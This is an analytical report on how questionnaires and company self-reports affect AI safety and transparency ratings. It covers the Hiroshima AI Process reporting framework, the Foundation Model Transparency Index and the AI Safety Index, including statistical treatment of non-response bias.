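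For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports from the first round, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found that open questions with no page limit allowed very different organisations to take part but made their answers hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details about particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Several organisations marked multiple questions "not applicable".

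The reports also differed in length, with 10 pages for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft (Brookings, *HAIP Report Annex*, 2026). Length is a poor measure of quality, especially because a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. But a reader comparing Anthropic with Microsoft on one practice may find a paragraph from one company and several pages from the other. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributes the wide variation partly to the questionnaire's lack of structure.

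The OECD revised the questionnaire after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version, launched in May, separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written descriptions. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

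Questionnaires can produce figures that would be much harder to get from company documents. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or use AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on their own. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach. These are counts of what organisations report, so some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without having said so.

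The OECD checks very little of what organisations report to it. Its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff verify that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they don't assess the substance of the answers. The OECD also warns readers that a listing on its website is not an endorsement.

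The only sanction the OECD can impose is to remove an organisation from the list if it turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Since the staff don't examine the substance of the reports, they would probably need a journalist, an employee or a rival to bring them the evidence.

Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. Grading the reports would be less popular with the organisations that submit them. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and heard objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports. Without grades, an organisation risks less by taking part, but readers have to work out for themselves which answers describe good practice. The AI Safety Index makes limited use of the reports, with an indicator that tracks whether a company has submitted one.

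### How questionnaires go wrong

Some questions are leading. The Future of Life Institute asks whether companies have a plan for keeping "the AGI you're trying to build" controllable, safe and beneficial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The wording implies that the company is trying to build AGI, and hardly any company would want to answer no. The question also doesn't specify what a plan has to contain. OpenAI linked to a page about its approach to safety, and Meta to its safety framework. Anthropic chose the option for a plan it had not published, but in the space for explaining why, it linked to its compliance framework.

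Other questions give companies more credit for how a policy is worded than for how well it protects employees. The institute listed seven forms of retaliation, such as dismissal and harassment, and asked which ones each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI objected to "the way this question is worded" and replied that its policy forbids retaliation, which under the law already includes dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. The objection is fair, because a general ban may protect employees as well as a long list does. However, a detailed list lets employees see their rights without asking a lawyer.

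A company can also tell from multiple-choice options which answer will look best. When the institute asked how independently whistleblowing investigators can act, it offered three options, ranging from needing management's approval to investigating senior managers and hiring outside experts without approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the last. Their answers may be accurate, but a company that wanted to look good could easily have picked the same option.

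A company can also tick a statement that its own explanation doesn't fully support. In reply to a question about tests before release, OpenAI ticked an option saying that testers may publish without its approval once the model is out. It explained in a comment that this applies to tests they run independently on the released model, while results from before release fall under a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. Google DeepMind ticked a statement that its documentation described all late changes to its model, but then wrote that the model card summary had not mentioned them. It pointed to fuller reports for an earlier model, 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship release. In both cases the comment is more accurate than the tick, so a rater who only counted ticks would give too much credit.

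Companies also apply different standards to themselves. OpenAI described its safety framework as still being implemented, while Google DeepMind said its own was fully implemented, at least as far as "the risks we have detected" require. OpenAI may be further behind, or it may have judged itself more strictly. Anthropic and Meta both said "substantially implemented" but didn't list what was missing, although the institute had asked them to. Without that list, outsiders can't compare the three levels.

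Even a true answer about a policy may be weak evidence of how a company behaves. Meta's answers describe a whistleblowing policy that covers many people and concerns, but the institute's reviewers concluded that the company's treatment of critics such as Sarah Wynn-Williams undermined the policy.

The hardest problem is that raters rarely verify answers. Z.ai, for example, ticked all five elements of an emergency response but attached no documents. One element was a successful test, within the past year, of returning a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The institute lists "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" among Z.ai's strengths. If that praise is based on the survey, its only support is five ticked boxes, which a company that had tested nothing could also have ticked.

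### Why raters publish the answers

Publishing the answers allows people who know more than the rater to challenge them, though it doesn't prove them true. Any Z.ai engineer can read the company's claim about its emergency tests and compare it with what happened. If Z.ai had told only the institute, its engineers could not have known there was anything to dispute.

Outside testers are especially well placed to contradict a company's answers. OpenAI says that METR published its findings on an earlier evaluation and confirmed that it had not changed its conclusions because of OpenAI's review. METR can say so if this is wrong, and readers can look up what METR wrote. Each of the eight organisations on Meta's list can also say whether it did the work that Meta describes. Specific answers are easier to disprove, so an answer that names a tester and a task is better evidence than a statement that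 a company works with "external experts".

Publishing the answers also lets readers find the rater's mistakes. The answer listed for OpenAI on whether it had released the same model version it tested is identical to Google DeepMind's and refers to Google's model, 3.1 Pro. This is almost certainly a copying error, so OpenAI's real answer is unknown, and anyone who relied on the published table would attribute Google's admission to OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the reviewers were given the same incorrect answer when they graded the two companies.

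The institute publishes the responses after grading, so outsiders can find errors only once the grades are final. Its methodology doesn't mention letting companies check how it has recorded their answers. Wan and colleagues let companies check their reports and scores before publication. A similar check would probably have caught a mistake as obvious as this one.

If their answers will be published, companies will leave out anything they want to keep from competitors or attackers. A public questionnaire can establish that a company protects its model weights, but it is a poor way to find out exactly how. Some raters in other industries therefore accept confidential answers, but employees, testers and journalists can't check those.

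## How much questionnaire answers change scores

AI companies that answer questionnaires tend to score higher than companies that don't. One reason is that the answers reveal facts that were not public before, and the company earns credit for them (the disclosure effect). Another is that companies that agree to answer may already be more open or more careful than the rest, so they would score higher even without a questionnaire (the selection effect). A company that hasn't answered could raise its score a lot by doing so if disclosure explains most of the gap, but only a little if selection does.

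The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the best evidence of how much questionnaire answers change scores, because its researchers have rated companies both with and without the companies' help. The effect is harder to measure in the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers combine questionnaire answers with everything else they know about a company in a few broad grades.

### What the first company reports added

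For the first transparency index, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies, which averaged 37 points out of 100. About six months later, they repeated the rating with the same 100 indicators and standards, but asked companies to report the information themselves. The 14 developers that did so averaged 58 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*).

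The team also recorded which facts had not been public when the process began. On average, companies supplied new information on 16.6 indicators, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average score would have been about 44.

This is the most direct measurement of the disclosure effect in either index, because it compares each company's report with what that company had already made public. New information accounts for about two thirds of the 21-point rise. Another two points or so came from the departure of Cohere and Inflection, which had scored below average. The rest probably came from newer models, documents companies had since published, and public facts the first search had missed.

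Companies' results varied widely around the average. Three companies entered the same model both times, so little had changed except the method. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1. New information made up roughly half of AI21's total, and it published its first model card for the model during the process. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

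A questionnaire works best on facts that a company has simply not bothered to publish. Companies were much more willing to reveal some things than others. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Companies' share of the available points rose from 17 per cent to 51 on computing power, but fell from 20 per cent to 7 on access to training data. Bommasani and colleagues link the fall to the legal risk of revealing data that may contain copyrighted, private or illegal material.

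### Why the average fell in 2025

In 2025 the average dropped to 40.69.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
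| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| Average of all companies rated | 37 | 58 | 41 | |

Wan and colleagues report two different 2025 scores each for Meta (31 and 28) and Anthropic (46 and 43). Only the higher scores fit the published average.

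Much of the drop in the average score came from changes in what the researchers rated and how, though Stanford University (2025) announced the results as a dip in transparency and pointed to the steep falls of Meta and Mistral. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also raised the standard for some points. Most companies had newer models, so OpenAI, for example, was rated on o3 instead of GPT-4.

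Five developers that had averaged 63 points in 2024 also left the index. The four that joined averaged 21.5, and none of them wrote its own report. The nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49 on average, so changes in which companies were included explain about 11 points of the 17-point drop. Among the seven that wrote their own reports both times, the average fell only from 56 to 54.

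Some companies did become less open. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta lost 29 points even though it wrote a report in both years, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Writing a report doesn't oblige a company to reveal anything. Google acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon acknowledged the same for 33.

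Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score then fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. These drops can't provide a useful estimate of how many points a company loses when it stops writing its own report, because the two cases are too different. Anthropic still discussed its scores extensively with the researchers, while Mistral's flagship had changed from an open model to a closed one.

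### The gap between the two kinds of report

In 2025, the seven company-prepared reports averaged 54 points and the six team-prepared ones averaged 25, a gap of 29. IBM's score of 95 widens this gap somewhat. The medians, 41 and 22, differ by 19.

The gap varies across the three parts of the index, which cover how companies build a model, the model itself, and what happens after release.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Share on which only company-prepared reports scored | Average points, company-prepared | Average points, team-prepared |
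|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 34 | 59% | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| The model itself | 30 | 17% | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| After release | 36 | 22% | 23.0 | 11.7 |

The point averages in the table are estimates from other published figures. Wan and colleagues write that companies without their own reports scored on 25, 57 and 51 per cent of the indicators in the three parts. Those shares would give these companies an average of 44 points, but they averaged 25. The numbers fit almost perfectly if the percentages instead mean that team-prepared reports earned 25, 57 and 51 per cent as many points as company-prepared ones.

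The percentages in the third column correspond to 33 indicators in total on which no team-prepared report earned a point. Twenty of them concern how companies build their models, including training costs and staff organisation. Few companies publish such facts unprompted, so this looks like an effect of asking companies to disclose them. But IBM alone satisfied six of the 33, and those six may show more about IBM than about reports in general.

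The gap for the post-release part is about as large in points, at 11, although this part includes many documents that companies normally publish, such as usage policies. The researchers and their AI agent had searched for these documents, so disclosure is a less convincing explanation for this gap. But it can't be ruled out, because this part also covers less public matters, such as how many people use a model and which governments buy it.

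Scores also change in the correction phase, when companies respond to their draft scores. This phase raised scores by 9.71 points on average in 2025, but by much less in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that eight of the ten companies contested their 2023 scores, asking for 8.75 more points on average but gaining only 1.25. The researchers were rating public information that year, whereas in 2025 companies could also add new facts, so much of the 9.71-point increase probably came from companies disclosing new information.

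The split between the two groups is also less clear in this phase, because Anthropic and DeepSeek did not write reports but did respond to their draft scores. They averaged 39 points, while the four companies that did neither averaged 18. Average scores rise with each step of participation, from 18 to 39 to 54. The disclosure effect would produce this pattern, but so would selection, if the most open companies are also the most willing to take part.

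### How much of the gap is selection

To check whether the companies that wrote reports were more open to begin with, Wan and colleagues compared companies on six indicators that can be satisfied only by acting in public, not by revealing a private fact in a report. The six are releasing the model's weights, releasing code for training and running it, publishing a change log, publishing terms of use, offering developers guidance on responsible use, and letting users see the intermediate text that the model generates before its answer. The companies that wrote reports still scored higher, averaging 4.6 out of six against 3.5 for the others.

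The report-writers were therefore probably already more open. How much of the 29-point gap this explains depends on how one extends the result to the other 94 indicators.

| Assumption | Points due to selection | Points left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| The groups differ by the same number of percentage points on every indicator | 18 | 11 |
| The ratio between the groups' scores stays the same | 13 | 16 |
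| As in the first row, but without the two indicators that every company satisfied | 27 | 2 |

The first row applies the difference of 1.1 points out of six, or 18 per cent, to all 100 indicators. The second uses a ratio instead, because the companies without reports scored about 77 per cent as much as the others on the six indicators. At the same ratio on the whole index, they would have averaged 41 points, 13 below the report-writers' 54. They actually averaged 25. The third row leaves out the change log and the terms of use because all 13 companies published both. On the remaining four indicators, the groups differ by 27 percentage points, which would explain nearly the whole gap.

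Each of these assumptions is defensible, and the sample is far too small to choose between them. If the six companies without reports had satisfied three more indicators in total, the estimate in the first row would fall from 18 points to under 10. Most of the difference also comes from two indicators, the guidance for developers and the intermediate text. Open weights are about equally common in both groups, and only IBM releases the code.

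The six indicators may also not represent the others. Even secretive companies have a reason to publish terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court. On the other hand, a company may publish a document because the raters asked about it, as AI21 did with its model card in 2024. The test would then wrongly count a disclosure effect as selection.

Comparing similar companies is another way to look for selection. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to other businesses, and every company of that kind wrote its own report. Among companies that serve both businesses and consumers, Google and OpenAI wrote reports and averaged 38 points, while the five that didn't averaged 27. That gap is 11 points, compared with 29 across all companies. This comparison is also fragile, because only two of these companies wrote reports and Anthropic, which didn't, outscored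 both. But it suggests that a lot of the overall gap reflects what sort of company writes a report.

The 14.2 points from 2024 remain the best guide to the disclosure effect, because the researchers measured them within each company. They are about half of the 2025 gap and lie between the 11 and 16 points in the first two rows of the table. This agreement is partly luck, since most of the indicators had changed by 2025 and the leftover points in the table also reflect public facts that the searchers missed. That disclosure and selection each account for half of the gap is therefore only a reasonable guess.

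Even a precise average would not help much in predicting how a report would change an individual company's score. AI21 gained 50 points and OpenAI gained 1 when they first wrote reports on models that the team had already rated. These gains differ too much to predict how a report would have changed xAI's score of 14.

### What answering is worth in the AI Safety Index

Answering the survey is one of the ten information-sharing indicators in the AI Safety Index. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if all ten indicators count equally, answering can add at most 0.43 to a company's score in that domain. Averaged across the six domains, this adds at most 0.07 to the overall score.

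The table gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades. The domain averages are approximate because they come from converting letter grades to numbers.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answered the survey** | | | | | | | |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
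| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| *Average* | *1.83* | *1.64* | *1.82* | *1.88* | *0.72* | *1.60* | *2.20* |
| **Did not answer** | | | | | | | |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
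| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| *Average* | *0.58* | *0.18* | *0.60* | *0.43* | *0.00* | *0.18* | *0.85* |

Compared with the spread from 0.33 to 2.66, an extra 0.07 is tiny. It can still change a letter grade, because the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, for instance, although a B- is worth 2.7. (The institute isn't entirely consistent. Its table gives OpenAI a C for 2.28, but its text calls the same score a C+.)

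xAI, which did not answer, got an F with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 it needed for a D-. Google DeepMind and Meta did answer, and without the 0.07 they would have slipped to a C- and a D. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud could also depend on it. All of this assumes equal weights and top marks for answering, and a reviewer who cared little about the survey would have made the effect smaller.

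Some evidence suggests that reviewers cared little about the survey. The institute's summary of their comments on information sharing covers system prompts, specifications of how models should behave, and companies' attitudes to regulation, but doesn't mention the survey. Z.ai answered it and still got a D, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, although the institute calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. However, scores within a letter grade can differ by up to 0.3, so Z.ai may have received some credit that the grade doesn't show.

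The effect seems to have been larger in the first edition, in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* gave xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) a C for transparency and communication, and the other four companies between a D+ and an F. IEEE Spectrum's article *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* reported that answering the questionnaire had raised the two companies' transparency scores.

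Answering the questionnaire may have kept xAI out of last place. Outside transparency, xAI got a D for current harms and an F in each of the four other domains. Its overall score was 0.75, a D-, just ahead of Meta's 0.65, an F. If xAI hadn't answered and reviewers had given it a D for transparency, as they did Google DeepMind, its overall score would have been about 0.58, assuming the domains counted equally. That is an F, and below Meta, though nobody knows what transparency grade xAI would have received without its answers.

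### What the content of the answers is worth

What companies reveal in their answers can also affect their grades. Two of the indicators that the survey covers in most detail are the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and its use of outside testers before release. With equal weights, the first can add up to 0.18 to the overall score and the second up to 0.12. The combined maximum of 0.30 is about four times the most a company can gain just by answering.

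Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy, for example, is rated 5.6 out of 10, based partly on survey answers. If a reviewer converted this rating into the same fraction of the top grade, it would add about 0.10 to the overall score, though some of that would come from Google's public code of conduct.

Answers can count against a company too. The Future of Life Institute cites OpenAI's admission that its outside tests finished late as evidence that companies leave the risks of internal use largely unexamined. It also criticises OpenAI and Google DeepMind for compensating their testers, which both had described in the survey. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so its candour can't have lowered its score much there. But a company that expects to be criticised for its answers has a reason to leave questions blank.

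### Three companies and a control

Comparing editions gives a rough test of how much answering the survey affects scores. xAI answered in every edition until 2026, when it stopped and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. A D requires at least 1.0, so its score dropped by at least 0.35. Losing the credit for answering can explain at most a fifth of that drop. The institute gives many other reasons, including reports that people used xAI's Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of children. DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F, and the institute mentions no change in whether it answered.

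Meta started answering the questionnaire in 2026 and rose from a D to a D+. The credit for answering could explain the higher grade, because Meta's score of 1.32 is so close to the cut-off. The credit is too small to explain Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth, since Meta finished 0.44 points ahead of Z.ai. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and run more tests of its models.

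Answering the questionnaire didn't protect Z.ai from poor grades when it had little to report. Z.ai kept answering, but its grade fell from a D to a D-. It got an F for risk assessment after telling the institute that it had commissioned no independent tests. It also got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, got a D-.

The current harms domain can serve as a control because the survey hardly covers it. Reviewers grade it mainly on safety benchmarks, safeguards, military work and publicly known incidents. Companies that answered the survey lead by 1.22 points in this domain, almost as much as their overall lead of 1.25, which suggests that their answers are not the main reason for their higher scores. Their leads are larger in risk assessment (1.46) and governance (1.42), which the survey covers closely.

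The difference of about 0.2 points may reflect what the answers contributed in those two domains, but with nine companies and grades this coarse, it could also be chance. Reviewers also saw the survey responses, which may have influenced their view of a company in every domain. But answering a survey can't improve a model's benchmark results, so most of the lead probably comes from differences between the companies that predate the survey.

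## Who answers, and how missing answers bias comparisons

Ratings that use questionnaires have gaps because some companies don't reply and others skip questions. These gaps can bias comparisons because companies that don't answer often differ from those that do. A comparison can end up ranking companies partly by how much they chose to say. Statisticians can work out how far gaps could distort a result, and some of their methods work even for a group as small as the leading AI companies.

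### Who has answered

The number of companies answering the Future of Life Institute's survey for the AI Safety Index rose from two to three and then to five.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 of 6: xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| July 2025 | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta |
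| July 2026 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI |

Zhipu AI and Z.ai are the same company. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) gives the number of respondents for December 2025 but doesn't name them, so the names in that row are inferred from the 2026 edition. The share of companies answering fell from 63 to 56 per cent in 2026. Meta answered for the first time and xAI stopped answering, which left the number of respondents unchanged, but the institute also added Mistral, which didn't reply.

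Participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell much more. Its researchers contacted 19 developers in 2024 and received 14 reports. In 2025 they contacted 23 and received seven, all from companies that had taken part the year before.

Wan and colleagues still rated six of the 16 companies that wrote no report, because of their importance to the industry. The ranking omits the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined, and Zhipu AI, which didn't respond. These absent companies would not necessarily have scored badly. In the study of White House commitments, Microsoft got 73 per cent, though Apple got only 13 per cent.

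Few companies are consistently open or consistently silent. Z.ai has answered all four of the institute's surveys but ignored the request from Wan's team. Meta wrote transparency reports in 2024 and 2025 but didn't answer the institute until 2026. In 2025, Anthropic stopped writing its own transparency report and started answering the institute's survey. A refusal is therefore weak evidence about a company's general attitude to disclosure.

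### Answering and rank

In July 2026, every company that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked above every company that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.88 to 0.87. The same was true in the previous edition. Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the top three, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If answering were unrelated to rank, five respondents would fill the top five of nine places only 1 time in 126. But this doesn't show answering caused the higher ranks, since companies that do more about safety may also be more willing to answer.

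The first edition supports this alternative. Anthropic didn't answer the survey in December 2024 and still came first, with a C, as Time reported. Zhipu AI and xAI did answer, and got a D and a D-. Google DeepMind and OpenAI didn't answer but finished ahead of them, both with a D+ according to the United Nations University. So Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already the top three before they all began to answer.

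The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means almost nothing, because their overall scores differ by only about 0.01. A single reviewer could change a company's score by that much by moving one domain grade one step.

### Why an answer is missing

How much a gap matters depends on its cause, and statisticians distinguish three cases.

An answer is *missing completely at random* if it is missing for a reason unrelated to the company's characteristics, such as the rater's email landing in a spam folder. The companies that answer then differ from the whole group only by chance. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this assumption implausible for people who decline voluntary surveys, although survey designers commonly rely on it.

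An answer can also be *missing for observed reasons*, such as a company's country or line of business. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the gaps aren't random. For example, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud haven't submitted reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they aren't based in G7 countries. If such a characteristic fully explains who answers, a rater can estimate the missing values from similar companies that did answer.

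The hardest case is when a company withholds an answer because of what it would reveal. For example, a company might skip questions about whistleblowing because it has no policy and doesn't want to admit it. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) calls this non-ignorable non-response. Comparing similar companies doesn't solve the problem, because two companies of the same size in the same country may still differ in whether they have something to hide.

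The choice between these assumptions can change an estimate a lot. In the 2025 transparency index, the seven company-prepared reports averaged 54 points. If chance alone had determined which companies prepared reports, 54 would also be the best estimate of the average if all 13 had prepared them.

But if business model explains which companies wrote a report, the estimate for all 13 companies falls to 46. Google and OpenAI, which serve both businesses and consumers, averaged 38, and Meta, which Wan's team classes as a consumer company, scored 31. Five of the six companies without reports share Google and OpenAI's business model, so each gets a 38, and the sixth, Midjourney, shares Meta's, so it gets a 31. If the six didn't write reports because they had little to disclose, the true figure could be lower still, but nobody can calculate how much lower from the seven reports.

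Some statisticians try to correct for this by looking for reluctance among the people who did answer. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, uses respondents' own ratings of their interview to rank them by willingness to cooperate, and extrapolates from the least willing to those who refused. For one question in an American election survey, the correction changed the results only modestly. AI companies also show signs of reluctance, such as skipped questions, but five respondents are far too few to extrapolate from this way.

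### The size of the bias

If a reader averages only the companies that answered, the error is:

**bias = Cov(R, Y) / r**

Y is a company's score, R is 1 if the company answered and 0 if it didn't, and r is the share of companies that answered. Cov(R, Y) is the covariance, which measures how answering and scores vary together. If high scorers are more likely to answer, the covariance is positive and the respondents' average is too high, while the average is too low if low scorers are more likely to answer. If answering is unrelated to scores, the expected bias is zero, however few companies reply. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* credits the underlying result to Bethlehem (1988), who used each respondent's probability of answering instead of a yes or no.

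The bias also equals the difference between the averages of respondents and non-respondents, multiplied by the share that didn't answer. Surveys are therefore more vulnerable to this bias when the two groups differ more or when fewer people respond, as *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) points out.

The AI Safety Index can be used to measure this bias because the institute scores companies whether or not they answer. In July 2026, the five respondents averaged 1.83 (a C-), while all nine companies averaged 1.27 (a D). The bias was therefore 0.56, which is the covariance between responding and score (0.309) divided by the response rate (0.556).

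In December 2024 the bias was in the opposite direction. Judging by the published grades, the two companies that responded averaged about 0.9 and all six averaged about 1.2, so looking only at respondents would have made the industry seem worse than the full ranking did.

### Worst-case bounds

Raters who don't know the missing values can still find the range in which the true average must lie by filling every gap first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried this for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the ranges were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to questions of cause and effect and many other problems in economics.

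In its 2026 survey, the institute asked each company whether it had commissioned independent safety tests before releasing its model. Four companies said yes, Z.ai said no, and four didn't answer. Based on the survey alone, the share of all nine that had commissioned tests could be as low as 44 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had, or as high as 89 per cent, if all of them had.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) make the same point about election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*. However large the sample, the people who respond provide no information about those who don't. If a pollster uses the middle of the range of possible values as an estimate, non-response alone can make it wrong by up to half the non-response rate. For the question about safety tests, that is 22 percentage points. Asking the five respondents more questions wouldn't help, because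 their answers would provide no information about the other four companies.

The same method shows how little the seven company-prepared reports in the 2025 transparency index can establish about all 13 companies. The seven scored 379 points in total. If the other six had also written reports, the average for all 13 could have been anywhere from 29, if those six had all scored 0, to 75, if they had all scored 100. The published average of 41 instead measures what the public could learn about the 13 companies that year.

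Assumptions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them step by step and reporting how much each one contributes.

| Assumptions | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that scores run from 0 to 100 | 29 | 75 |
| No company would score lower with its own report than with the researchers' report | 41 | 75 |
| In addition, no company would gain more than 50 points | 41 | 64 |

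The assumption in the second row is fairly safe, because writing a report doesn't remove a company's existing documents from the internet, although its staff might overlook some of them. The 50-point limit is less safe, because it comes from one company. AI21 Labs gained 50 points when it first wrote a report on a model the researchers had already rated, and another company could gain more. Even the narrowest range includes both earlier estimates, 46 and 54.

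Bounds can also show which parts of a ranking are secure. The 13 companies form 42 pairs in which one company wrote a report and the other didn't. Without any assumptions, the order of any of these pairs could change if all 13 wrote reports. The assumption in the second row settles five pairs: Anthropic stays ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, and DeepSeek stays ahead of Meta. The 50-point limit settles another ten. For example, xAI could reach at most 64 points, which would still leave it below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The order of the other 27 pairs could still change.

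### Two companies with the same practices

An invented example shows how not answering a questionnaire changes a company's ranking. A rater scores companies yes or no on ten practices, such as having a whistleblowing policy. Two companies, Alder and Birch, follow the same seven, and each has published documents that prove three of them. Alder answers the rater's questionnaire truthfully, and Birch doesn't reply.

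The rater awards a point for each practice supported by evidence. Alder gets three points from its documents and four from its answers. Birch gets only three, all from its documents. A third company, Cedar, follows just five of the practices but has published documents on all five, so it gets five points without answering the questionnaire.

| Company | Practices followed | Points from documents | Points from answers | Score | Rank |
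|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Cedar | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Birch | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

This ranks the companies correctly on transparency but misplaces Birch on safety, where it should tie with Alder and finish ahead of Cedar. The rater also can't tell Birch from a company that follows only three practices and has published documents on all three.

Birch loses four points because it has four good practices that it hasn't written about publicly. If it had published documents on all seven, it would have lost no points by not answering the questionnaire. Under this kind of scoring, a company that doesn't answer therefore loses the most points if it has many good practices it hasn't published, and hardly any if it has few.

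### When silence hides weaknesses

Under the rule in this example, a truthful answer can never lower a company's score, because a missing answer already counts as zero. But reviewers who grade by judgement, as they do for the AI Safety Index, may give a company that doesn't answer the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose Alder and Birch each follow only two of the ten practices and have published documents on those two. Alder answers the questionnaire and admits that it doesn't follow the other eight. Birch doesn't answer, and a reviewer who doesn't want to assume the worst gives it half a point for each of the eight unknowns. Alder scores 2 and Birch scores 6, although they are equally bad. A company gains by not answering whenever reviewers assume its practices are better than they are.

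The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading sheets show how missing answers could bias comparisons. One item covers whether companies have committed to notifying governments about dangerous models. OpenAI's entry is "No policy", based on its survey answer. The entries for xAI and Mistral, which didn't answer, are "No information found". The institute advised OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities but gave no such advice to xAI or Mistral, although they may have no policy either.

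OpenAI also drew criticism for admitting that its outside tests finished late. The institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how the timing of outside tests related to internal use, but the published survey includes another company's answer, "Before". Companies that left the question blank avoided this criticism, whatever they had done.

These examples show that a reviewer can have more specific faults to hold against a company that answers than against one that doesn't. They don't prove that OpenAI lost marks or that the silent companies gained any. xAI and Mistral both got an F overall.

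### Unanswered questions

Participation figures overstate how much companies have revealed, because a company counts as a respondent even if it skips many questions. In the July 2026 survey, the number of answers varied widely by question.

| Question | Answers from the nine companies |
|---|---|
| Did independent organisations test the model before release? | 5 |
| How independently can whistleblowing investigators act? | 3 |
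| What ties do the outside testers have to the company? | 2 |
| Do staff agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns? | 2 |
| How quickly must the company deal with whistleblowers' reports? | 1 |
| How many technical safety staff does the company have? | 1 |

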